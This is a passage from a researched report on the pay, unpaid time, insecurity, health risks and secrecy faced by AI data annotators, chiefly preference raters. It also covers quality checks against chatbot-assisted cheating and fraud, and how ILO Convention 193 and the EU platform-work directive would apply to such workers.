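The studies of Kenya also share contributors. Joan Kinyua and Ephantus Kanyugi, who lead the Data Labelers Association, helped to plan WageIndicator's survey and were among GIZ's experts. Two of the union members who co-wrote Pidoux and colleagues' study were also among GIZ's experts. These reports may agree partly because they draw on the same people's experiences.

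### Pay by the hour, task and month

Pay figures are easy to misread because they come in different units. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) reports that some data-labelling jobs pay as little as $1.77 per task. But a letter from US legislators, described in UCLA Anderson Review, gives $1.77 as an estimate of the median hourly wage on Mechanical Turk. The per-task figure is probably this hourly estimate with the wrong unit.

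The table lists figures in different units separately. Two of its rows come from *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (2025), by Rojas, a reporter for the news agency AFP.

| Type of pay | Workers | Amount | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Platform workers in Egypt (Raymond and colleagues) | $1.22 on average | Minimum wage of about $0.71 |
| Hourly | US data workers (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | $15 median | Federal minimum of $7.25 |
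| Hourly | Annotators for Meta's Community Alignment, five countries | $28–90 | US federal minimum of $7.25 |
| Piece rate | Karya's workers on Pariksha | 10 rupees per item, or about $1.44 an hour | India's national floor of about $0.27 an hour; state minimums are higher |
| Piece rate | A Venezuelan data worker in Colombia (Rojas) | 5–25 cents per task | Depends on the time per task |
| Monthly | Data workers in Kenya (WageIndicator) | About $170 for women and $200 for men, from their main source of data work | Most reach the minimum wage; few reach a living income |
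| Monthly | Mostly moderators in Kenya (Pidoux and colleagues) | Most often $251–500 | National average of $590 |
| Monthly | Platform workers in Egypt (Raymond and colleagues) | $59 on average | Full-time minimum wage of $147 |
| Advertised | Outlier's experts, including Malay speakers (Rojas) | $30–50 an hour | Malaysia's minimum of about $2 an hour |

The Egyptian workers look well paid in one row of the table and badly paid in the other. Their $59 a month is well under half the minimum wage, but they spend only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Their hourly pay is above the minimum wage, which comes to about 71 cents an hour over a 48-hour week. Raymond and colleagues also put their pay slightly above Egypt's average of $1.01 an hour. However, three-quarters of them depend on this income to pay their bills, and nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month.

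In Kenya, 94% of the women and 72% of the men in WageIndicator's survey earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, after adjusting for hours. The men earned more per month, probably because some worked very long hours. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the gap between 94% and 72% amounts to about six people.

Far fewer earned enough to live on. Two in ten men and no women earned at least WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which adds the costs of self-employment, such as insurance, internet access and electricity, to ordinary living expenses. One worker told the Data Labelers Association that three jobs together brought in less than $300 a month.

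The American median of $15 an hour is about twice the federal minimum wage, but many states set a higher minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum was $13.75. The median respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year at $15 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

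Rojas reports that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours, while its parent company, Scale AI, says its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Hardly anyone would knowingly work for hours for a cent, so Rojas's figure may describe unusual tasks, or ones that took much longer than the platform expected. Without a record of how long tasks take, we can't use either statement to work out what a typical annotator earns.

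### Do preference work and rarer languages pay more?

People who judge chatbot answers may earn more than those who label images, but the evidence is limited. The worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* wrote prompts and evaluated the replies for a Scale AI subsidiary, starting at $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour across five countries, but that range doesn't show what its Hindi annotators earned. Its lowest rate was about 19 times what Karya's workers earned on Pariksha, although both projects collected comparisons. Projects that publish their pay may also pay more than those that don't.

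The evidence on rarer languages is even weaker. Outlier advertised work in Malay at $30 to $50 an hour, the same range as for biology and for computer coding in Spanish. This suggests a language can count as a scarce skill. But Malay has tens of millions of speakers, so its rate may not apply to rarer languages, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many paid hours a person will get.

Pay that depends on where people live could cancel out any premium for a rare language. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt pay $450 overseas. That is one person's estimate, but Scale AI says it takes the regional cost of living into account. A Hausa speaker in Kano could therefore earn much less than one in London for the same comparison, even if the speaker in Kano knows more about local food.

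Being scarce gives annotators little bargaining power when only one developer wants their language. If a small language has only 200 people willing to compare answers, and they refuse a low rate, the developer may drop the language or use an AI judge. There seems to be no survey comparing pay across languages for the same task in the same country, so none of this has been properly tested.

### Unpaid hours

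Annotators often spend time looking for tasks, taking tests and reading instructions without pay. Two-thirds of the US respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for that time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another three hours without pay effectively earns $13.59 an hour, or $11.76 if they wait eight hours. Both are below Missouri's minimum wage of $13.75.

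The general formula is

real hourly pay = hourly rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

It also works for piece rates, such as Pariksha's 10 rupees per item, which came to 120 rupees an hour. Suppose another vendor offers the same rate but pays nothing for waiting, tests or training. The next table assumes ten unpaid hours of tests and training per person and covers two jobs. The first lasts six weeks, with 20 paid hours a week. In the second, 1,000 people share 100,000 comparisons, each judged three times, which would take 25 hours per person.

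| Job | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, 3 hours of waiting a week | 120 | 28 | 97 rupees ($1.17) |
| Six weeks, 8 hours of waiting a week | 120 | 58 | 81 rupees ($0.97) |
| 25-hour job, no waiting | 25 | 10 | 86 rupees ($1.03) |

Unpaid training reduces hourly pay most in short jobs, which may be the only jobs available in a small language. To make up for ten hours of unpaid training on top of the 25-hour job, the vendor would have to pay 14 rupees per item instead of 10.

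Training is often unpaid. In the US survey, 56% of independent contractors were not paid for it, compared with 10% of full-time employees. More than half of all respondents were not paid for the tests that qualify them for jobs. One respondent pointed out that a person can pass such a test and then get no work. In Kenya, women in WageIndicator's survey worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

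Time limits can leave annotators unpaid for work they have done. A Telus worker said that a rater who spends ten minutes checking a video may be paid for only the five minutes that the task allows. A former Outlier worker described having two hours to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules, and earning nothing if the attempt failed. Fairwork reports that Remotasks has started paying for time spent loading and reviewing a task before annotation begins, so platforms can change at least some of these rules.

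### Lost work and missing wages

Many data workers have only short contracts. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts lasted, 15 had less than three months and seven had no contract. Nearly all the shortest contracts were at Sama. Some workers stay longer through renewals, and 20 of 55 respondents had been renewed at least three times. But each time a contract comes up for renewal, the employer can easily let the worker go. GIZ says that some Kenyan employers time contracts to end before workers qualify for regular benefits.

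Kenyan labellers can see even a few months of job security as progress. WageIndicator presents CloudFactory's new three- and six-month contracts as a sign that the Data Labelers Association's campaigning is starting to work.

Platform workers can lose their income without warning when software flags their account. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months for "violating community guidelines" and got only what looked like an automated reply from support. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that software had flagged it for no good reason. Platforms say they keep their explanations vague to avoid helping scammers. The union's report describes a worker with nearly $1,000 in a suspended account who waited two years to get it back.

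Late payment and non-payment are common too. Of Fairwork's respondents, 31% had at some point gone unpaid for work, and 38% had been paid late. Only 35% felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan in Colombia, told Rojas that one employer failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after a change to its payroll software.

Moving money across borders adds further delays and costs. One Egyptian worker said that Clickworker holds earnings from Microsoft's task platform for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that the money reaches the worker's card at the start of the next month. In the same survey, 120 people said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their earnings.

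In the best-known payment dispute, labellers in Kenya suddenly lost access to Remotasks in March 2024, and they say it still owed them money. Its parent company told Rojas that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it closed accounts because their owners had broken its rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as completed, since labellers might include work that a reviewer had not yet approved and the company might not. Only the company has the full records, so outsiders can't easily check.

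Fairwork's scores give a rough idea of which platforms have rules against such problems. Fairwork awards up to two points each for pay, working conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Translated, one of the two vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference, scored 8 out of 10 in 2025. Prolific, which academics often use to find survey participants, scored 5, Appen 3, Remotasks 2 and Clickworker 1, while Mechanical Turk and Microworkers scored 0. Both of Remotasks' points were for working conditions, not pay.

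Fairwork awards points only for what it can confirm, so a low score may mean only that it found no evidence of fair practices. High scores depend partly on written policies. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms, and Fairwork says it still needs to check whether the changes help workers in practice. Clickworker received its single point for paying on time and for all completed work, even though it can hold a worker's money for 39 days.

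### Disturbing material and health

Most evidence of psychological harm comes from people who review violent or sexual material for hours a day. Among Pidoux and colleagues' respondents, nearly all of them moderators, 86% reported high emotional stress and 75% reported a lack of psychological support. GIZ describes moderators with depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, some of whom struggle to return to normal social life. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Equidem recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm in a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, though some workers may have reported more than one incident. None of these studies compared moderators with similar people in other jobs.

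The pace of moderation probably adds to the stress. One moderator in Colombia told Equidem that a normal shift involved 700 to 1,000 cases, at an average of 7 to 12 seconds each. These figures are not quite consistent, because 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take little more than three hours. But even if the cases filled an eight-hour shift, the moderator would have only about 30 to 40 seconds for each.

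*Time* reported in 2023 that Sama had paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to review tens of thousands of passages for OpenAI, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The passages included hate speech and detailed descriptions of murder and child sexual abuse. The workers labelled text to help OpenAI detect and filter such material, which is closer to moderation than to comparing answers. The project also dates from ChatGPT's development, so it is poor evidence of what preference annotators earn or see today, though people often cite it as an example of what it takes to train a chatbot.

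Labelling images can be just as distressing. Kanyugi told Rojas that he had outlined wounds in photographs of dead people, and that nobody provided mental health support.

Preference work can involve disturbing material too, especially when annotators test whether a chatbot will answer dangerous questions. In lawsuits against Scale AI, workers say they had to discuss topics such as suicide and poisoning with a chatbot. In the US survey, which covers many people who rate search results or chatbot answers, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. The survey doesn't separate people who compare chatbot answers from those who watch violent videos, so it can't show how often preference work causes harm.

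The risk probably varies greatly within preference work. Choosing between two explanations of fertiliser is unlikely to traumatise anyone, while a safety project might consist almost entirely of requests about violence and abuse. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 comparisons in the small language involve such requests, and three people judge each one. If all 200 annotators share this work equally, each spends 12.5 hours on it. If 150 of them decline, the other 50 spend 50 hours each. A developer with thousands of annotators can give each person much less of this work.

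The right to decline may also protect workers less than it appears to. Most of the US respondents who had to sign consent forms could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying said opting out might leave no tasks to do. GIZ reports that moderators in Indonesia who take wellness breaks can miss their productivity targets or have to make up the time without pay.

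The companies dispute parts of this account. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta told Equidem that it requires its contractors to provide 24-hour on-site support from trained practitioners. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims about its contractors. Scale AI told Rojas that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers an anonymous hotline. These policies may well not reach every worker, particularly where a subcontractor manages the work.

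Long hours cause problems even when the material is harmless. Six in ten of WageIndicator's respondents found their work mentally exhausting, and some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or more than 50 a week. Edwin Mwaura, the labeller with eight years' experience, said some colleagues get back pain from sitting for 16 or 18 hours a day. Low pay encourages these hours because people take on several jobs to earn enough.

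### Secrecy agreements

Companies use secrecy agreements to protect unreleased products, client names and users' data, but in practice the agreements often keep workers from discussing more than that. Two-thirds of Pidoux and colleagues' respondents listed strict confidentiality among their problems, and 83% feared reprisals for speaking up. GIZ reports that moderators avoid discussing distressing material with relatives, or even therapists, because they believe their agreements forbid it.

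Secrecy can also make it harder to find the next job. One US contractor said she couldn't describe her experience in enough detail on her résumé. Fuentes could not tell Rojas which company owed her the $900.

Anonymity offers little protection to annotators who work in a small language. If a developer employs 20 speakers of one language and a newspaper quotes one of them, colleagues and managers may easily guess who it was. This could discourage annotators from speaking to researchers, or even from answering a survey that doesn't ask for names.

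### Why people want the work

Many data workers want to keep their jobs, but with better conditions. Pidoux and colleagues say this even of the moderators, who object to how companies treat them, not to moderation itself. An earlier Oxford Internet Institute study, based on 152 interviews and a survey of 456 online gig workers in six African and Southeast Asian countries, found risks, but also benefits such as higher pay and more autonomy.

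Flexibility is especially valuable to people who can't easily work elsewhere. In the US survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability. One contractor had switched to online work after catching Covid three times in a campus job, and a mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or slept, because the family couldn't afford childcare. In Karya's randomized trial, high wages and flexible hours drew more women into work. The trial measured how many women accepted a job, not whether they were better off a year later.

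Whether annotators earn more than they would elsewhere depends on what other jobs they could get. The Egyptian workers earn slightly more per hour than the national average, but 60% of them have a science or technical degree, so they might expect above-average pay in any job. For a graduate with no other offer, $1.22 an hour from home may be the best option. Kinyua said of her time as a labeller that the pay was low, "but at least I was earning something".

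A single order could be welcome to speakers of a small language even if it never leads to a career. At $5 an hour, 125 hours of comparisons would earn each of the 200 annotators $625, about three times what the average man in WageIndicator's survey earned in a month from his main source of data work. Someone with a farm or a teaching job could gladly accept that, but anyone who gave up other work for it would need a new income when the order ended.

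## Do pay and working conditions affect the quality of the labels?

Pay and working conditions probably do affect the quality of the labels, but researchers have tested only parts of the argument. Annotators who earn little per task, or who expect to lose the job next month, have reason to hurry, take on several jobs at once or let a chatbot do the work. If their judgments get worse, the model trained on them will get worse too. Experiments show that pay can change how carefully people work, although on some tasks extra care makes no difference. No trial seems to have varied annotators' pay or conditions and then measured the trained model.

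### Experiments with pay

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that higher pay on Mechanical Turk increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. In one experiment, people who were paid more to sort traffic-camera pictures into chronological order sorted more of them, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

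Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve quality too. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 added typos. They then promised some workers an extra dollar however well they did, and others an extra dollar only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos, on average, than workers with no bonus. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, average pay in that group was 97 cents, compared with $1.50 in the group that always got the dollar.

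Mechanical Turk clients can reject work and pay nothing, so workers have to guess how good it needs to be. When Ho and colleagues promised to pay anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos than those given no such promise. They suggest that higher pay helped because people had more to lose if the client rejected their work. Mason and Watts's instructions may have made the required standard clearer, which would explain why higher pay made no difference in their study.

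The risk of losing 50 cents seems to have made people more careful, which complicates the claim that bad conditions produce bad data. But the tasks took only minutes, so they aren't evidence of how months of insecure income affect someone's work.

Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pictures, but made little or no difference when people transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. People who spent longer on the proofreading and picture tasks did better, with proofreaders finding 0.42 more typos for each extra minute spent. Time made no clear difference in the transcription tasks. Workers already got 95% of the handwriting right, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the speech right, but apparently couldn't make out the remaining words even with more effort.

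Comparing chatbot answers probably takes both effort and skill. A bonus might motivate an annotator to read two long answers to the end or look up a fertiliser dose, but it won't help them understand a dialect they don't speak.

The form of payment matters as well as the amount. Mao, Kamar and colleagues found in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that payment schemes with similar total pay led to different accuracy and speed. In another Mechanical Turk experiment, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, people were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. That could be a bad way to collect preferences, because an annotator who knows what dahu is but expects the others not to would earn more by choosing the animal charity.

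### Why piece rates reward haste

At Pariksha's rate of 10 rupees per item, an annotator who spent half the usual five minutes on each item would earn 240 rupees an hour instead of 120, unless somebody caught the errors. Suppose hurrying raises the error rate from 16% to 30%, and one item in ten is a hidden test with a known answer.

| | Careful annotator | Hurried annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | 12 | 24 |
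| Hourly pay without checks | 120 rupees | 240 rupees |
| Failed tests per hour | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Hourly pay if each failed test costs 10 rupees | 118 rupees | 233 rupees |
| Hourly pay if each failed test costs 228 rupees | 76 rupees | 76 rupees |

Refusing to pay for failed tests barely reduces the reward for hurrying. To remove that reward, the vendor would have to deduct 228 rupees per failure, which would take more than a third of a careful annotator's pay. Easier tests are fairer because careful annotators lose less. If careful annotators failed only 2% of the tests and hurried ones failed 15%, the vendor would have to deduct about 357 rupees per failure, but a careful annotator would lose only about 9 rupees an hour.

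When annotators rush, the developer still pays 10 rupees per judgment, but the judgments are worse and it needs more of them. At an error rate of 30%, it needs nearly three times as many comparisons as at 16%.

Annotators paid by the hour gain nothing by rushing, so vendors may set time limits to keep them from working too slowly. If the limits are too short for careful work, annotators will rush anyway.

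### How often crowdworkers use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early attempt to measure chatbot use on Mechanical Turk, estimated that 30–40% of workers used chatbots for writing tasks, according to Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*.

A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, produced similar figures. When 161 people summarised scientific abstracts, detection software attributed about a third of the summaries to chatbots. In a second test, the researchers asked some people not to use a chatbot and showed them the abstract as an image to make the text harder to copy. The estimated share of chatbot-written summaries fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of the 31 people with the clearest signs of chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

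A more recent estimate is lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted answers that they didn't seem to have typed themselves. Some of them may have had help from another person rather than a chatbot. But the true rate of chatbot use could be higher, because this method would miss someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it.

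*AI in Surveys* describes a survey of around 800 Prolific users, in which nearly a third said they had used AI to answer survey questions but fewer than 10% did so often. Their most common reason was needing help expressing their thoughts. Annotators who have to explain their choices in a second language, as many did for HelpSteer3-Preference, may well need the same help.

A study funded by Prolific found a much lower figure, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study flagged fewer than 1% of around 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. It looked for software that completes whole surveys, so it didn't measure how many people paste in a chatbot's answers.

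Cox (2026) reported in September that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors check their work for AI use. Neither report gives figures on how common the practice is.

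All the measured rates concern written answers or surveys. Nobody seems to have measured how often annotators ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. This would be hard to measure, because a click can be the only record of a choice between A and B.

### Why this defeats the purpose

If an annotator secretly submits a chatbot's choice as their own, the developer pays a human annotator's rate for an opinion it could have bought far more cheaply from an AI judge, and records it as a human preference.

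Using several annotators may not help, because those who consult the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose three people judge each pair, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of copying the same chatbot. At least two will copy it on 26% of pairs, making its choice the majority label. If the chance is 9%, this happens on only about 2% of pairs. Annotators who copy a chatbot will also agree with one another unusually often, so a method that infers reliability from agreement could rate them as the most reliable.

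Some projects let annotators consult a language model, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* seems to have done. This can be reasonable if the developer knows about it and the annotator still makes the decision.

Secret use of language models is hard to catch even in a widely spoken language such as Hindi. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) had four native Hindi speakers judge whether a person or a language model wrote each of 800 texts. The speakers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. The paper also reports an alpha of 0.67, but the two measures should be almost identical if all four speakers labelled every text, so one of the figures may be wrong. Neither measures how often the speakers were right.

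Agrahari and colleagues also built a detector that translates a text into another language and back. AI-written text tends to change less than human writing. The detector did better than others in Hindi, but its accuracy depends on the translation model, and many small languages don't have a good one.

Text that annotators paste from a chatbot may be easier to catch in a language like Zarma, because the chatbot's grammar is bad. But the vendor needs a Zarma speaker to spot the errors, and they won't appear if annotators explain their choices in English. Asking for spoken reasons, as Karya did, at least makes it harder to copy and paste a chatbot's answer.

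### Spam, shared accounts and false claims

Scale AI's work for Google is one of the best-documented cases of fraud. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine, which obtained internal documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, people flooded a programme meant for experts with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors said that nobody verified applicants' degrees and that many spammers got paid. Some spammers were caught but came back using a VPN to hide their location. One former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in a single team.

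Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The public evidence doesn't show how much spam reached Google or whether it affected a model.

Low pay can't be the whole explanation for poor labels, since one former contributor said that people "made so much money". Better pay attracts fraudsters as well as skilled annotators, so a vendor that raises its rates may also need to improve its checks.

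Insecure work gives people other reasons to break the rules. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of interviews by The Verge, describes WhatsApp groups in which annotators share tips on using AI tools, disguising their location and keeping several accounts. A spare account lets an annotator keep working if another is suspended, but a developer may count the opinion of someone with three accounts three times. With a rented account, like the one Dinesh Raj offers in Salem, the person who passed the screening test may not be the one doing the work.

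False claims of fluency are less well documented. The former Scale AI manager said that workers often weren't native English speakers, although many people are fluent in a second language. There seems to be no published count of people who pretended to speak a small language to get annotation work. They would be hard to spot from their choices alone, because chance could easily hide the difference between guessing and honest work in a small sample. On 20 shared pairs, someone guessing between A and B would match an honest annotator about 10 times, while two honest annotators with InstructGPT's level of agreement would match about 15 times.

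### The usual checks and what they cost

**Hidden test questions** are the only one of these checks supported by an experiment on preference data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds on 90 Prolific annotators. Some were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who passed all the ordinary-looking tests were more accurate on the remaining pairs than people who failed any. The instructions were worse at separating accurate annotators from less accurate ones, probably because they are easy to recognise. Disguised tests can therefore identify careful annotators, but the experiment did not show that they make annotators more careful.

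Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. If a longer test makes careful people almost certain to pass, they can work a little less carefully and still expect to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this adjustment, the effect of luck on who passes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions, when it would otherwise shrink exponentially. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. Some honest annotators will therefore miss a bonus through bad luck even on a fairly long test.

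The researchers chose their test questions from the pairs on which an English reward model was most confident. A poor Hausa reward model might be confident in a wrong answer, such as that dahu is an animal charity, and the test would then penalise annotators who answered correctly. A Hausa speaker therefore has to check the answers, and write new questions if annotators start sharing answers.

A vendor can check annotators by showing them the same item twice, even if no one at the vendor reads the language. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using repeated items to monitor preference annotators, alongside checks by experts. But someone who always picks the longer answer will pass, as will someone who asks a chatbot both times. Honest annotators can fail, because people often change their minds when two answers are close.

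Identity and location checks can stop one person from opening several accounts, but a passport doesn't prove that its owner speaks Gondi. In the keystroke study, people with suspicious answers were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. A shared location may indicate fraud, but honest annotators in a village might all use the same internet connection.

Blocking whole countries is much cruder. According to Landymore, Scale AI documents called for excluding or removing contributors from places including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A ban on Kenya would exclude most of the world's Kikuyu speakers, even though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

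Checking for signs of AI use can also cost honest annotators their pay. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot use, the most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. About 39% had rejected submissions, the same share had blocked workers, and 16% had withheld payment. A Nigerian who learned "delve" at school could be suspected of using a chatbot because they write good English. Scale AI has made this kind of mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company files that listed some workers as cheats and others as "mistakenly banned".

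Peer review, in which one speaker checks another's work, can catch errors that software misses. But it takes time from people who could be making comparisons, and reviewers paid per item have the same reason to hurry as annotators paid that way. In a team of 20, the reviewer may also be related to the annotator. A vendor with no other speakers of the language can't easily tell whether the two disagree because of dialect, or whether they agree because they are covering for each other or both used a chatbot.

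### The missing trial

The pay experiments mostly used short tasks with known answers, while studies of working conditions, such as the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, collected workers' accounts of their jobs but did not test their labels. There seems to be no experiment on whether secure contracts, paid waiting time or mental health support improves annotators' preference comparisons in any language.

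Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix comparisons from many sources, including AI, so they can't judge an annotator by how well the final model performs. A trial could avoid this problem by keeping each group's data separate. A vendor could randomly assign 100 Hausa speakers to hourly pay or to a piece rate that would earn them the same at a careful pace. Both groups would judge the same 5,000 pairs, and the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's choices. They would then test both models on pairs that other Hausa speakers had judged with particular care.

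At five minutes per comparison and $5 an hour, the 10,000 training judgments would cost about $4,200 in wages. Each person would work for only about eight hours, which is too short to study job security. That would take months. A vendor planning to introduce longer contracts could run such a study by offering them first to a randomly chosen half of its annotators, so that researchers wouldn't have to make anyone's conditions worse on purpose.

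## What protects annotators?

Few annotators have legal protection they can rely on in practice. Employees of an outsourcing firm have employee rights under national law but may have no claim against the developer whose orders shape their work. Independent contractors on a platform often have no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or notice. A June 2026 treaty would help contractors most, but no country appears to have ratified it.

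### Whom the new treaty covers

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. Governments, employers and unions vote at its conference, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against the convention. According to RIPESS (2026), a network of solidarity-economy groups, 11 governments abstained, including those of India, Germany and Britain.

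The Convention defines a platform as a company or person that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The work can be online, and the contract can call the worker an employee or a contractor. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling and content moderation among the jobs the Convention covers. De Stefano (2026), a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, adds in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the negotiating record supports leaving out simple job boards.

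This definition should cover freelancers on platforms such as Outlier. It probably doesn't cover people who work directly for an outsourcing firm, in an office with human supervisors, as Sama's employees did. The Convention also covers workers supplied to a platform by an intermediary or subcontractor, so a lawyer could argue that some outsourced employees qualify. But Meta was Sama's customer, and a court would first have to decide that Meta's or Sama's software made one of them a platform.

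The table applies the definitions in the Convention and in the EU's directive on platform work to several kinds of annotator. The less certain answers are inferences from the two texts, and no court has ruled on them.

| Annotator | Convention 193, if their country ratifies it | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer in Kano on a piece-rate platform | Yes | No, because the work takes place outside the EU |
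| Freelancer in Tallinn on the same platform | Yes | Yes |
| Employee in a vendor's office in Nairobi | Probably not | No |
| Speaker whom a university hires directly | Probably not | Probably not |
| Unpaid volunteer, as in Aya | No | No |

People who annotate in very small languages may often be in the last two rows. If a university finds 20 speakers through a village school and pays them directly, there is no platform for the Convention to regulate. Countries can also exclude some workers from the Convention after consultation, according to Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026).

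### What it would change

The Convention would require platforms to pay what they owe on time and in full, and to explain any deductions. A company that holds earnings for 39 days, as one Egyptian worker said Clickworker does, might have to defend the delay. But the right to a minimum wage applies only to employees, and governments need only consider introducing one for contractors. National law and the contract would determine what a contractor is owed, so a platform that doesn't pay for tests, training or waiting could continue not to.

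Some contractors could gain a minimum wage by showing that they are really employees. Governments must make sure platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the work is done and paid for. An annotator who can't set a price, choose a method or find other clients would have a reasonable case. But the Convention doesn't presume that platform workers are employees, so in many countries the annotator would still have to prove it.

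**Closed accounts.** A platform would have to tell people before they start how it uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about their work. If software withheld their pay or suspended their account, they could ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. But a platform could argue that the wording requires much less, and there is little record of what the employers' and workers' spokespersons meant by it because they negotiated this article in private.

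A proper review of account deactivations could help many workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey wasn't about annotators, but Scale AI's leaked list of "mistakenly banned" workers suggests that annotation platforms make similar errors.

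**Disturbing material.** Platform workers could stop work that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger, "without suffering undue consequences". De Stefano thinks this should protect an online worker who faces harmful content. This right is easier to apply to a courier in a storm, because psychological harm can build up over months and no single text might count as an imminent danger. Much would depend on whether governments treated a loss of future tasks as an undue consequence. The Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying feared such a loss.

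### When it takes effect

The Convention will come into force only after two countries ratify it, and it will bind each country twelve months after that country ratifies, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still asking their labour minister to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify it. Even if two countries ratified that month, the Convention would not bind any country until December 2027.

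Ratification matters most in the countries where annotators live, because the Convention applies to platforms that operate in a country's territory and to people who work there. Kenya could therefore ratify it and apply it to an American platform with workers in Nairobi, even though the United States voted against it. Kenya and the Philippines are not listed among the governments that opposed the Convention or abstained. Within a week of the vote, a Philippine labour group called for ratification (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*). India's abstention makes early ratification there less likely, which is a setback for annotators in dozens of low-resource languages.

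Governments that do ratify will have to work out many of the details themselves. The ILO had planned to adopt a recommendation with more specific guidance alongside the Convention, but ran out of time.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) goes further than the Convention. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. For existing contracts, the presumption applies only from 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, while the Convention requires human involvement only in a review that the worker has to request. People who work through a subcontractor must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly.

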